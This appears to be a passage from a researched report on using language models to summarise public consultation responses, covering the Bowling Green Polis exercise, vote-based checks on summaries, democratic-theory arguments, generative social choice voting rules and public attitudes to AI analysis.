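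The limit on input length has eased further since then. Models in the DeliberationBank tests read up to 1,000 opinions at once, so a conversation of 600 short statements no longer needs splitting. Tools for large consultations still use batches, however, and the tests on parliamentary debates showed that some newer models still neglect the middle of a long text.

Small and his co-authors also asked Claude to vote on the statements, and its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive group. This does not prove that the summaries were biased, since a model can vote like one group and still summarise both fairly, but it is a reason to have people from both groups check them.

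### Bowling Green in 2025

Seven years later, the surrounding county used Polis to ask what people wanted the area to be like in 25 years. According to PBS, Google's technology incubator Jigsaw had approached the county with Sensemaker, a new tool for analysing the answers. *We Asked. You answered*, a public report by the local firm Innovation Engine, reports that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas in 33 days.

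Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and summarised each topic. The report marks these summaries with an asterisk, which ISED did not do for its model-written text. It also advises readers to verify conclusions before basing decisions on them. The organisers published the full data.

The summaries mostly list subjects and leave out what people thought about them. For example, one sentence reads "The future of the Bowling Green airport and parking solutions were also discussed". That sentence is unlikely to be false, but a planner learns almost nothing from it.

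Eight groups of volunteers then reviewed the results alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations, which became nine priorities in the *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The plan came out 13 months after voting closed. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* describes the exercise as producing insights "in minutes rather than months", which may be true of the sorting and drafting.

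How well the results represent the county is also debatable. Anyone could join, and the organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can tell which residents were missing. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national successor that avoided this problem by recruiting a representative sample of about 2,500 Americans.

### How votes help to check a summary

In a free-text consultation, it is hard to tell what people think of proposals they don't mention. If five people ask for a new bypass and nobody else mentions it, a model might write that residents want a bypass, although the others may object to it or may never have considered it. On Polis, other participants vote on the proposal. If 60 agree, 170 disagree and 30 pass, an official can see that the model's claim is wrong without reading more comments.

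In Bowling Green, each idea received about 263 votes on average. These votes allowed the head of the county government to cite over 80% positive feedback on redeveloping the riverfront, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* A free-text consultation could have shown him only how many people mentioned the idea. Voting also includes people who write nothing, about 90% of participants in a typical Polis conversation.

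Votes can reveal opposition that a list of topics does not show. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which used the Bowling Green votes to prepare for the county's next comprehensive plan, found that residents disliked more billboards along the interstate. They also disliked branding the city as an "AI capital" and were only mildly positive about "tech hub". The strategic plan still lists attracting technology companies as a priority. The volunteers may have had good reasons, and recruiting companies is different from adopting a slogan, but residents can compare the plan with the votes and ask about any mismatch.

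An overall percentage can hide a minority view. If everyone in a group that makes up 80% of voters agrees with an idea and everyone else disagrees, overall agreement is 80%. *Community Sentiment Analysis* therefore separates ideas that all groups supported from those that divided them.

Votes have limits as a check. The average participant in Bowling Green voted on 131 ideas, about 3% of the total. Polis favours statements that are new, already have high agreement or help to distinguish the groups, so the ideas each person sees are not a random selection. The votes also apply only to the exact statement people saw. If a model merges "more bus routes" and "free buses" into "better public transport", the votes on the original statements don't show how many people support the new one. Small and colleagues suggest having the model cite the statements behind each claim, so that a report can show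 the votes on those statements beside it.

A tick-box question can provide a similar check on a free-text consultation. New Zealand's online form included a yes-or-no question, and the model was prompted to follow the ticked answer by default when labelling someone a supporter or an opponent. The answer largely determined the label, so agreement between the two proves little. Officials could have hidden the answer from the model, had it label the written comments alone, and then compared its labels with the ticked boxes. This would have given them an approximate error rate for thousands of submissions with very little extra work.

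### Letting participants correct the summary

Votes are less useful for finding a point that the summary leaves out, because someone first has to notice that it is missing. The person who made the point is well placed to notice, so human facilitators in meetings repeat back what a group has said until its members confirm it.

Small and colleagues also planned to show Polis participants a short summary of their own group's view on one topic and collect their feedback while the conversation was still open. They also proposed a tool for summary writers, in which a model rates how well a draft represents each comment and highlights the worst cases. This tool would depend on a model's judgement, which matched people's ratings poorly in the later DeliberationBank tests. The pilot tested neither idea with participants, though the paper cites earlier research in which users' feedback helped to find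 errors in AI systems.

The other consultations offered weaker forms of correction. New Zealand's summary invites people to write in if they have concerns about how it reflects their submissions, but the minister received it in March 2025 and the public saw it only in May. The summary also does not show how the model labelled each submission, so someone could not tell from it if the model had recorded their opposition as "unclear". In Bowling Green, a committee reviewed how the 2026 analysis interpreted the votes, but its members came from the volunteer planning groups.

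A department could test participant correction by sending a random sample of respondents the draft summary and the themes assigned to their own comments. It could count how many say their main point is missing, and ask an official who has not seen the draft to check whether they are right. The people who reply may be the most committed, and a campaign could tell its members to demand more space in the summary. Officials could limit this problem by accepting corrections about what a person said, but using votes or theme counts to decide how common the view was.

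## Theoretical arguments about what to leave to a model

Evaluations of how often a model mislabels comments can't settle how many wrong labels a government should accept, or whether an official ought to read the comments even if the model makes no mistakes. The answers depend on what a consultation is for, which is a question for democratic theory.

### Four reasons to keep the summary with people

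Van der Meer and his co-authors argue that sensitive tasks need a plurality of human perspectives because interpretation is subjective. A summary by one reader presents a single reading as the public's view. But an official is also a single reader, and a small consultation may have only one analyst. Subjectivity is therefore a reason to have several readers, and this applies as much to a lone official as to a lone model. Van der Meer's chapter even suggests that developers could preserve a variety of perspectives by training models on a range of opinions instead of one annotator's labels.

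The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that human analysts' biases tend to cancel out, because each analyst can read only a limited amount, whereas one model can repeat the same bias everywhere. Suppose that one analyst in five overlooks complaints told as personal stories. Across 50 consultations, each read by a different analyst, these complaints would be missed about ten times. If one model with the same bias read all 50, they would be missed every time. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) suggests that models may misread informal comments and favour people who know how to write to a bureaucracy, because they learn to summarise mainly from formal texts such as news articles and government reports.

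Even if analysts' biases cancel out across consultations, that does not help people whose complaint was left out of the summary of the only consultation they answered. The biases also have to differ to cancel out, and colleagues who follow the same guidance may share some. Still, a group that loses out every time has a more serious grievance than one that loses out occasionally.

A government could respond by having a varied ensemble of models read each comment. How much this helps depends on how alike the models are. If *n* readers' judgements correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the number of fully independent readers they are worth:

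independent readers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With the HyEnA annotators' agreement of 0.34 as a rough proxy for *r*, five people are equivalent to 2.1 independent readers. If five runs of one model correlated at 0.9, they would be equivalent to 1.1, and further runs would add almost nothing. A mix of models from different companies should do better, although Törnberg's results on dialect show they can still share a bias. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models lack the diversity of perspective that makes discussion valuable, even when prompted to supply it. However, some of the variety among people is only carelessness. A department can measure how much its models disagree before deciding whether an ensemble is worth using.

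Another reason to rely on people is that summaries steer policy, so someone must answer for them. Lazar and Manuali point out that governments can hold human analysts accountable for errors, but not a model. A defender of automation can reply that the official who signs the report answers for it, as ministers already do for work by consultants. This is a good reply if the official can check the draft, since an official who signs without looking at any comments can't defend the summary, even if they take the blame for it. Checking is easier with a tool that links every label to a comment.

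The last reason would apply even to a perfect model. In Leiden University's *This is how artificial and human intelligence work together to strengthen democracy*, van der Meer regrets that citizens' assemblies can now have a model summarize a transcript, because he thinks members come to understand each other better while working on the text together.

This argument is weaker for a consultation, in which respondents never meet and the reader may be a hired consultant. Analysts also tend to read samples, so most comments may go unread, while a model can process every one. But processing a comment does not make anyone more sympathetic to its author. If reading has value in itself, it matters most that the decision-makers do some of it.

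### Formal decisions and informal discussion

Lazar and Manuali judge uses of language models against six democratic values: equality, citizens' authority over those who act for them, participation, conciliation between competing interests, the chance to change one's mind by engaging with others, and collective intelligence. They conclude that models should be kept well away from formal decision-making. They see more promise for them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, argue with each other and hold leaders to account.

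Much of Lazar and Manuali's argument is about conciliation. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result because they can see how officials counted it. If a model reads everyone's views and writes a consensus statement, the losing side can't inspect or reproduce that step, or rule out that someone manipulated the model. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics lacks proposals, and suspect that some generated statements win approval because they are vague enough to hide disagreement.

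They object less to using models to summarise consultation responses, which they consider compatible in principle with democratic values. They think it might even help participation by allowing governments to handle more comments. They worry about inaccuracy, because any summary is likely to help one side, and if its accuracy is easy to challenge, the other side has a reason to dismiss it. They cite an analysis of comments to a US agency in which models often introduced subtle but significant changes of meaning. They hold software to a higher standard than people, partly because developers can work on its weaknesses directly. They think models "definitely could" extract public input much more effectively, given careful criteria for a good summary.

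Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024, so their evidence on performance is dated. Their argument about conciliation is less dated, because a more accurate model is not necessarily easier to inspect. A consultation falls between their two categories because it is a formal government process that produces advice. The objection to opaque decisions is therefore weaker here, unless ministers treat the summary as a decision. Even advice can be attacked, though. New Zealand's minister, for example, blamed bots for the 88% opposition to his bill, but the contradictions in the model's prompts would have given him a better argument against the result.

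Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic, but they accept and build on the distinction between formal decisions and informal discussion. They argue that AI should help far more people to deliberate. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Open comment periods let everyone write, but respondents rarely engage with each other, and agencies struggle to learn much from so many comments. Software can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions, all at little extra cost per participant. They say none of this requires AI to make judgements on participants' behalf.

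That is hard to maintain for summaries. Someone or something has to decide whether two objections are the same and whether a point deserves a sentence, and both decisions are judgements on participants' behalf. Enríquez and colleagues recognise part of the problem and cite the lower scores for minority views in DeliberationBank. They recommend that people validate what the model writes and that the model offer several options, because a single recommendation can anchor readers.

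They also distinguish software that finds agreement among statements people wrote from software that writes the consensus itself, which may replace deliberation instead of supporting it. On this view, it is safer to show how many people support a citizen's own sentence than to ask a model for a better one.

### Standards for a machine summary

Beth Simone Noveck proposes criteria of the kind Lazar and Manuali ask for in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published in August 2026. She sets four standards for the summary itself:

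- Fidelity: it matches what people actually said.
- Plurality: it preserves their variety and disagreement.
- Traceability: readers can follow it back to the underlying comments.
- Contestability: the people it represents can challenge it.

She adds that what a government hears should connect clearly to its decisions, because otherwise consultation risks becoming a performance that makes people cynical.

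A summary can meet some of these standards and fail others. In the invented boiler scheme example, "The plan costs too much" merges four objections. It is faithful to each comment and traceable to all four, but it fails on plurality because it leaves out who pays. Checking fidelity and traceability won't reveal an omitted point, so only contestability helps the person whose point was left out, and only if they read the summary. None of the standards has a natural threshold, so a department could claim to meet them all by publishing a few quotations and an email address. The same standards could fairly be applied to summaries written by people, many of which would fail on traceability.

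### A voting rule that chooses the statements

Another response to opacity is to have a model write statements and predict who would endorse them, then use a published voting rule to choose among them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually deals with a fixed list of options. In this method, any sentence could be an option, and the aim is to choose a slate of *k* statements that represents *n* people proportionally.

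The rule works in rounds:

1. The model looks for the statement that *n/k* of the people not yet represented would rate as highly as possible, judged by the least enthusiastic of those *n/k*.
2. The rule adds that statement to the slate and assigns it to the *n/k* people predicted to rate it highest.
3. It sets those people aside and repeats the process until the slate has *k* statements.

If the model writes and predicts perfectly, the slate has a property called balanced justified representation. This means that if a group of at least *n/k* people would all rate the same possible statement at 5 or higher, at least one of them receives a statement that they rate at 5 or higher. The same holds for any other rating.

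The proof starts with the first member of the group whom the rule sets aside. Until that round, the whole group was still waiting, so a statement that *n/k* people would rate at 5 or higher was available. The rule must have chosen one at least as good, and this person was among the *n/k* who liked it most. The guarantee covers only one member, and the others may do worse.

Suppose 100 citizens comment on a plan to replace a library with a van, and the slate has five statements. Each statement represents 20 people.

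| Group | Members | Statement they would rate highest |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 48 | Children need somewhere to do homework. |
| Jobseekers | 20 | People without a computer rely on the library's. |
| Villagers | 20 | A van would reach places that have no library. |
| People with poor sight | 12 | No other branch lends large-print books. |

Everyone gives their own group's statement the top rating and the others a lower one. The rule chooses the parents' statement twice, perhaps in two versions, and the jobseekers' and villagers' statements once each. The jobseekers are a united group of 20, so they have a claim to representation.

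The 12 people with poor sight have no such claim. They are in the last round with the eight remaining parents, and the rule scores the last statement by the least satisfied of these 20 people. This would probably produce a compromise such as "Keep the library open", which doesn't mention large print. The 12 would have a claim only if the slate had at least nine statements, because nine would lower the threshold to just over 11 people.

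For a slate of *k* statements, the guarantee covers united groups that make up at least 1/*k* of respondents. A slate would need 20 statements to cover every such group of 5%, the top of the band that DSIT calls "very few". Campaign responses increase the number of statements needed to cover other groups, because they reduce those groups' share of the total. If the Independent Water Commission had counted every response equally, a slate of fewer than 29 statements would not have guaranteed coverage for the direct respondents, even if they were all united.

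The guarantee therefore protects the balance of a summary better than it protects rare points. It would rule out the invented high street summary that gave three of its five sentences to the 20% who supported the closure. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a successor with the same main title, gives a similar example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side satisfies an older, weaker guarantee but misleads the reader, whereas the balanced version gives the majority nine-tenths of the space. The paper's method limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements.

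### What happens when the model is wrong

In tests of the original method, GPT-4o predicted how a person would rate a statement from their written answers and their ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

Writing the statements was harder, because GPT-4o struggled to identify people who could agree with each other when given a single prompt. It did write good statements when given a group. Fish and colleagues therefore used clustering software to form several groups, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. HyEnA divides the work similarly.

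Boehmer and colleagues worked out how such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose that every predicted rating is within *b* points of the truth, and that each statement the model writes wins at least a share *g* of the support that the best possible statement would win. If there are no other errors, the guarantee changes in two ways:

- A group needs *n/k* divided by *g* members to have a claim.
- The rating it can count on for one of its members falls by 2*b*.

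The loss is 2*b* because two errors can add up. A person's support for a good statement can look *b* points too low, and their support for the statement they receive can look *b* points too high.

If *b* is 1 and *g* is 0.8, the threshold in the library example rises from 20 people to 25, so the jobseekers lose their claim. A group of 25 who would all give some statement a 6 can be sure only that one member will receive a statement which that member rates at 4. If *b* is 3, the group is guaranteed nothing. Boehmer and his co-authors prove that no rule can avoid losing 2*b* in the worst case, but their method did much better than that in simulations.

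The guarantee depends on the model's worst prediction, because *b* has to cover it. So *b* could be well above 1 even though the average error is 0.93. Errors may also be larger for some groups than for others. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), models predicted political preferences more accurately for people who were younger, liberal or college-educated.

Later methods try to rely less on the model. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that Fish and colleagues prompt a model to maximise a goal and assume that it succeeds. It instead builds a fairness rule into how the text is generated. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) applies the balanced guarantee to opinions that people actually wrote, so the model doesn't need to invent statements. It also requires the chosen opinions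 to differ from each other. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) looks for one statement that a whole population could accept, using a rule that gives larger groups more power to block a statement.

### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested their method on opinions about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population by gender and 2020 vote. The participants described their views at length and rated five example statements. The method condensed these answers into five new statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

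Another 100 residents then rated the slate, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali describe the other 16 as seeing a significant divergence, but 15 of them chose "well" or "very well".

However, a much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all 100 people's answers and asked for five statements, 78 of 100 raters chose one of the top two ratings. With so few raters, chance could explain the difference. A more direct test of the guarantee is to find the largest group whose members would all prefer, by the definition's standard, the same statement from the other slate. This group had five people for the new method and nine for the simple prompt, both well below the 20 needed for a claim.

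Abortion is also an easy topic for a model, since its training data must contain every common position. The participants spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers, which is more than many people would spend on a consultation. The raters had not written any of the comments, so the pilot does not show whether the original participants would have recognised their own views.

Boehmer and colleagues tried their version on less detailed material, including comments by 41 people from the 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green. Their slate scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a simple prompt. GPT-4o gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the pilot's. In a test on reviews of an obesity drug, a simple prompt scored higher without the reviews (3.15) than with them (2.75). Similarly, GPT-3.5 had done better without the Dutch comments.

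For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on the model's predictions. Participants would vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants. The government would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements showed that it had ignored a group of at least *n/k* people. This would answer much of Lazar and Manuali's objection, because the losing side could inspect real votes. But participants would have to come back and vote on enough statements, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that on platforms such as Polis each person evaluates only a small fraction of them.

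### What the public accepts

People may reject a summary for reasons these theories leave out. In July and August 2023, researchers held three-hour workshops with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023). They also interviewed ten people who had responded to a consultation or written to a public body, and nine representatives of transport organisations.

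Most participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, more so than with AI drafting replies to letters. They thought computers were good at analysing data and did not expect a personal answer to a consultation. But their support depended on accurate results, human oversight and someone being accountable for mistakes. Like Lazar and Manuali, they seemed to hold AI to a higher standard than they held people.

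Some participants doubted that oversight would work, because civil servants might trust the output too much to check it properly or might lose the skills to do so. A minority pointed out that officials might already be careless. In their principles for the department, participants asked it to start small, compare the AI's results with human analysis of the same responses, and be open about using AI.

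These were small discussion groups, so the findings can't show what share of the country agrees. Most people in the workshops had never answered a consultation and did not find the subject very important. They had also heard the department's proposed safeguards before giving their final opinions, which probably made them more favourable. However, the demand for oversight came up again in Nesta's 2025 sessions on Consult.

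The transport organisations, which had more at stake, were broadly comfortable with the idea but worried that software might disregard an important point because only one respondent had made it, or miss what a carefully worded response implied. They cared more about the quality of the analysis than its speed, and expected a person to consider what they had written. One said of the effort that goes into a response, "the hope is that somebody will think about it". Some also doubted that faster analysis would bring faster results, because they blamed delays on the time ministers took to decide what to do about unwelcome findings.
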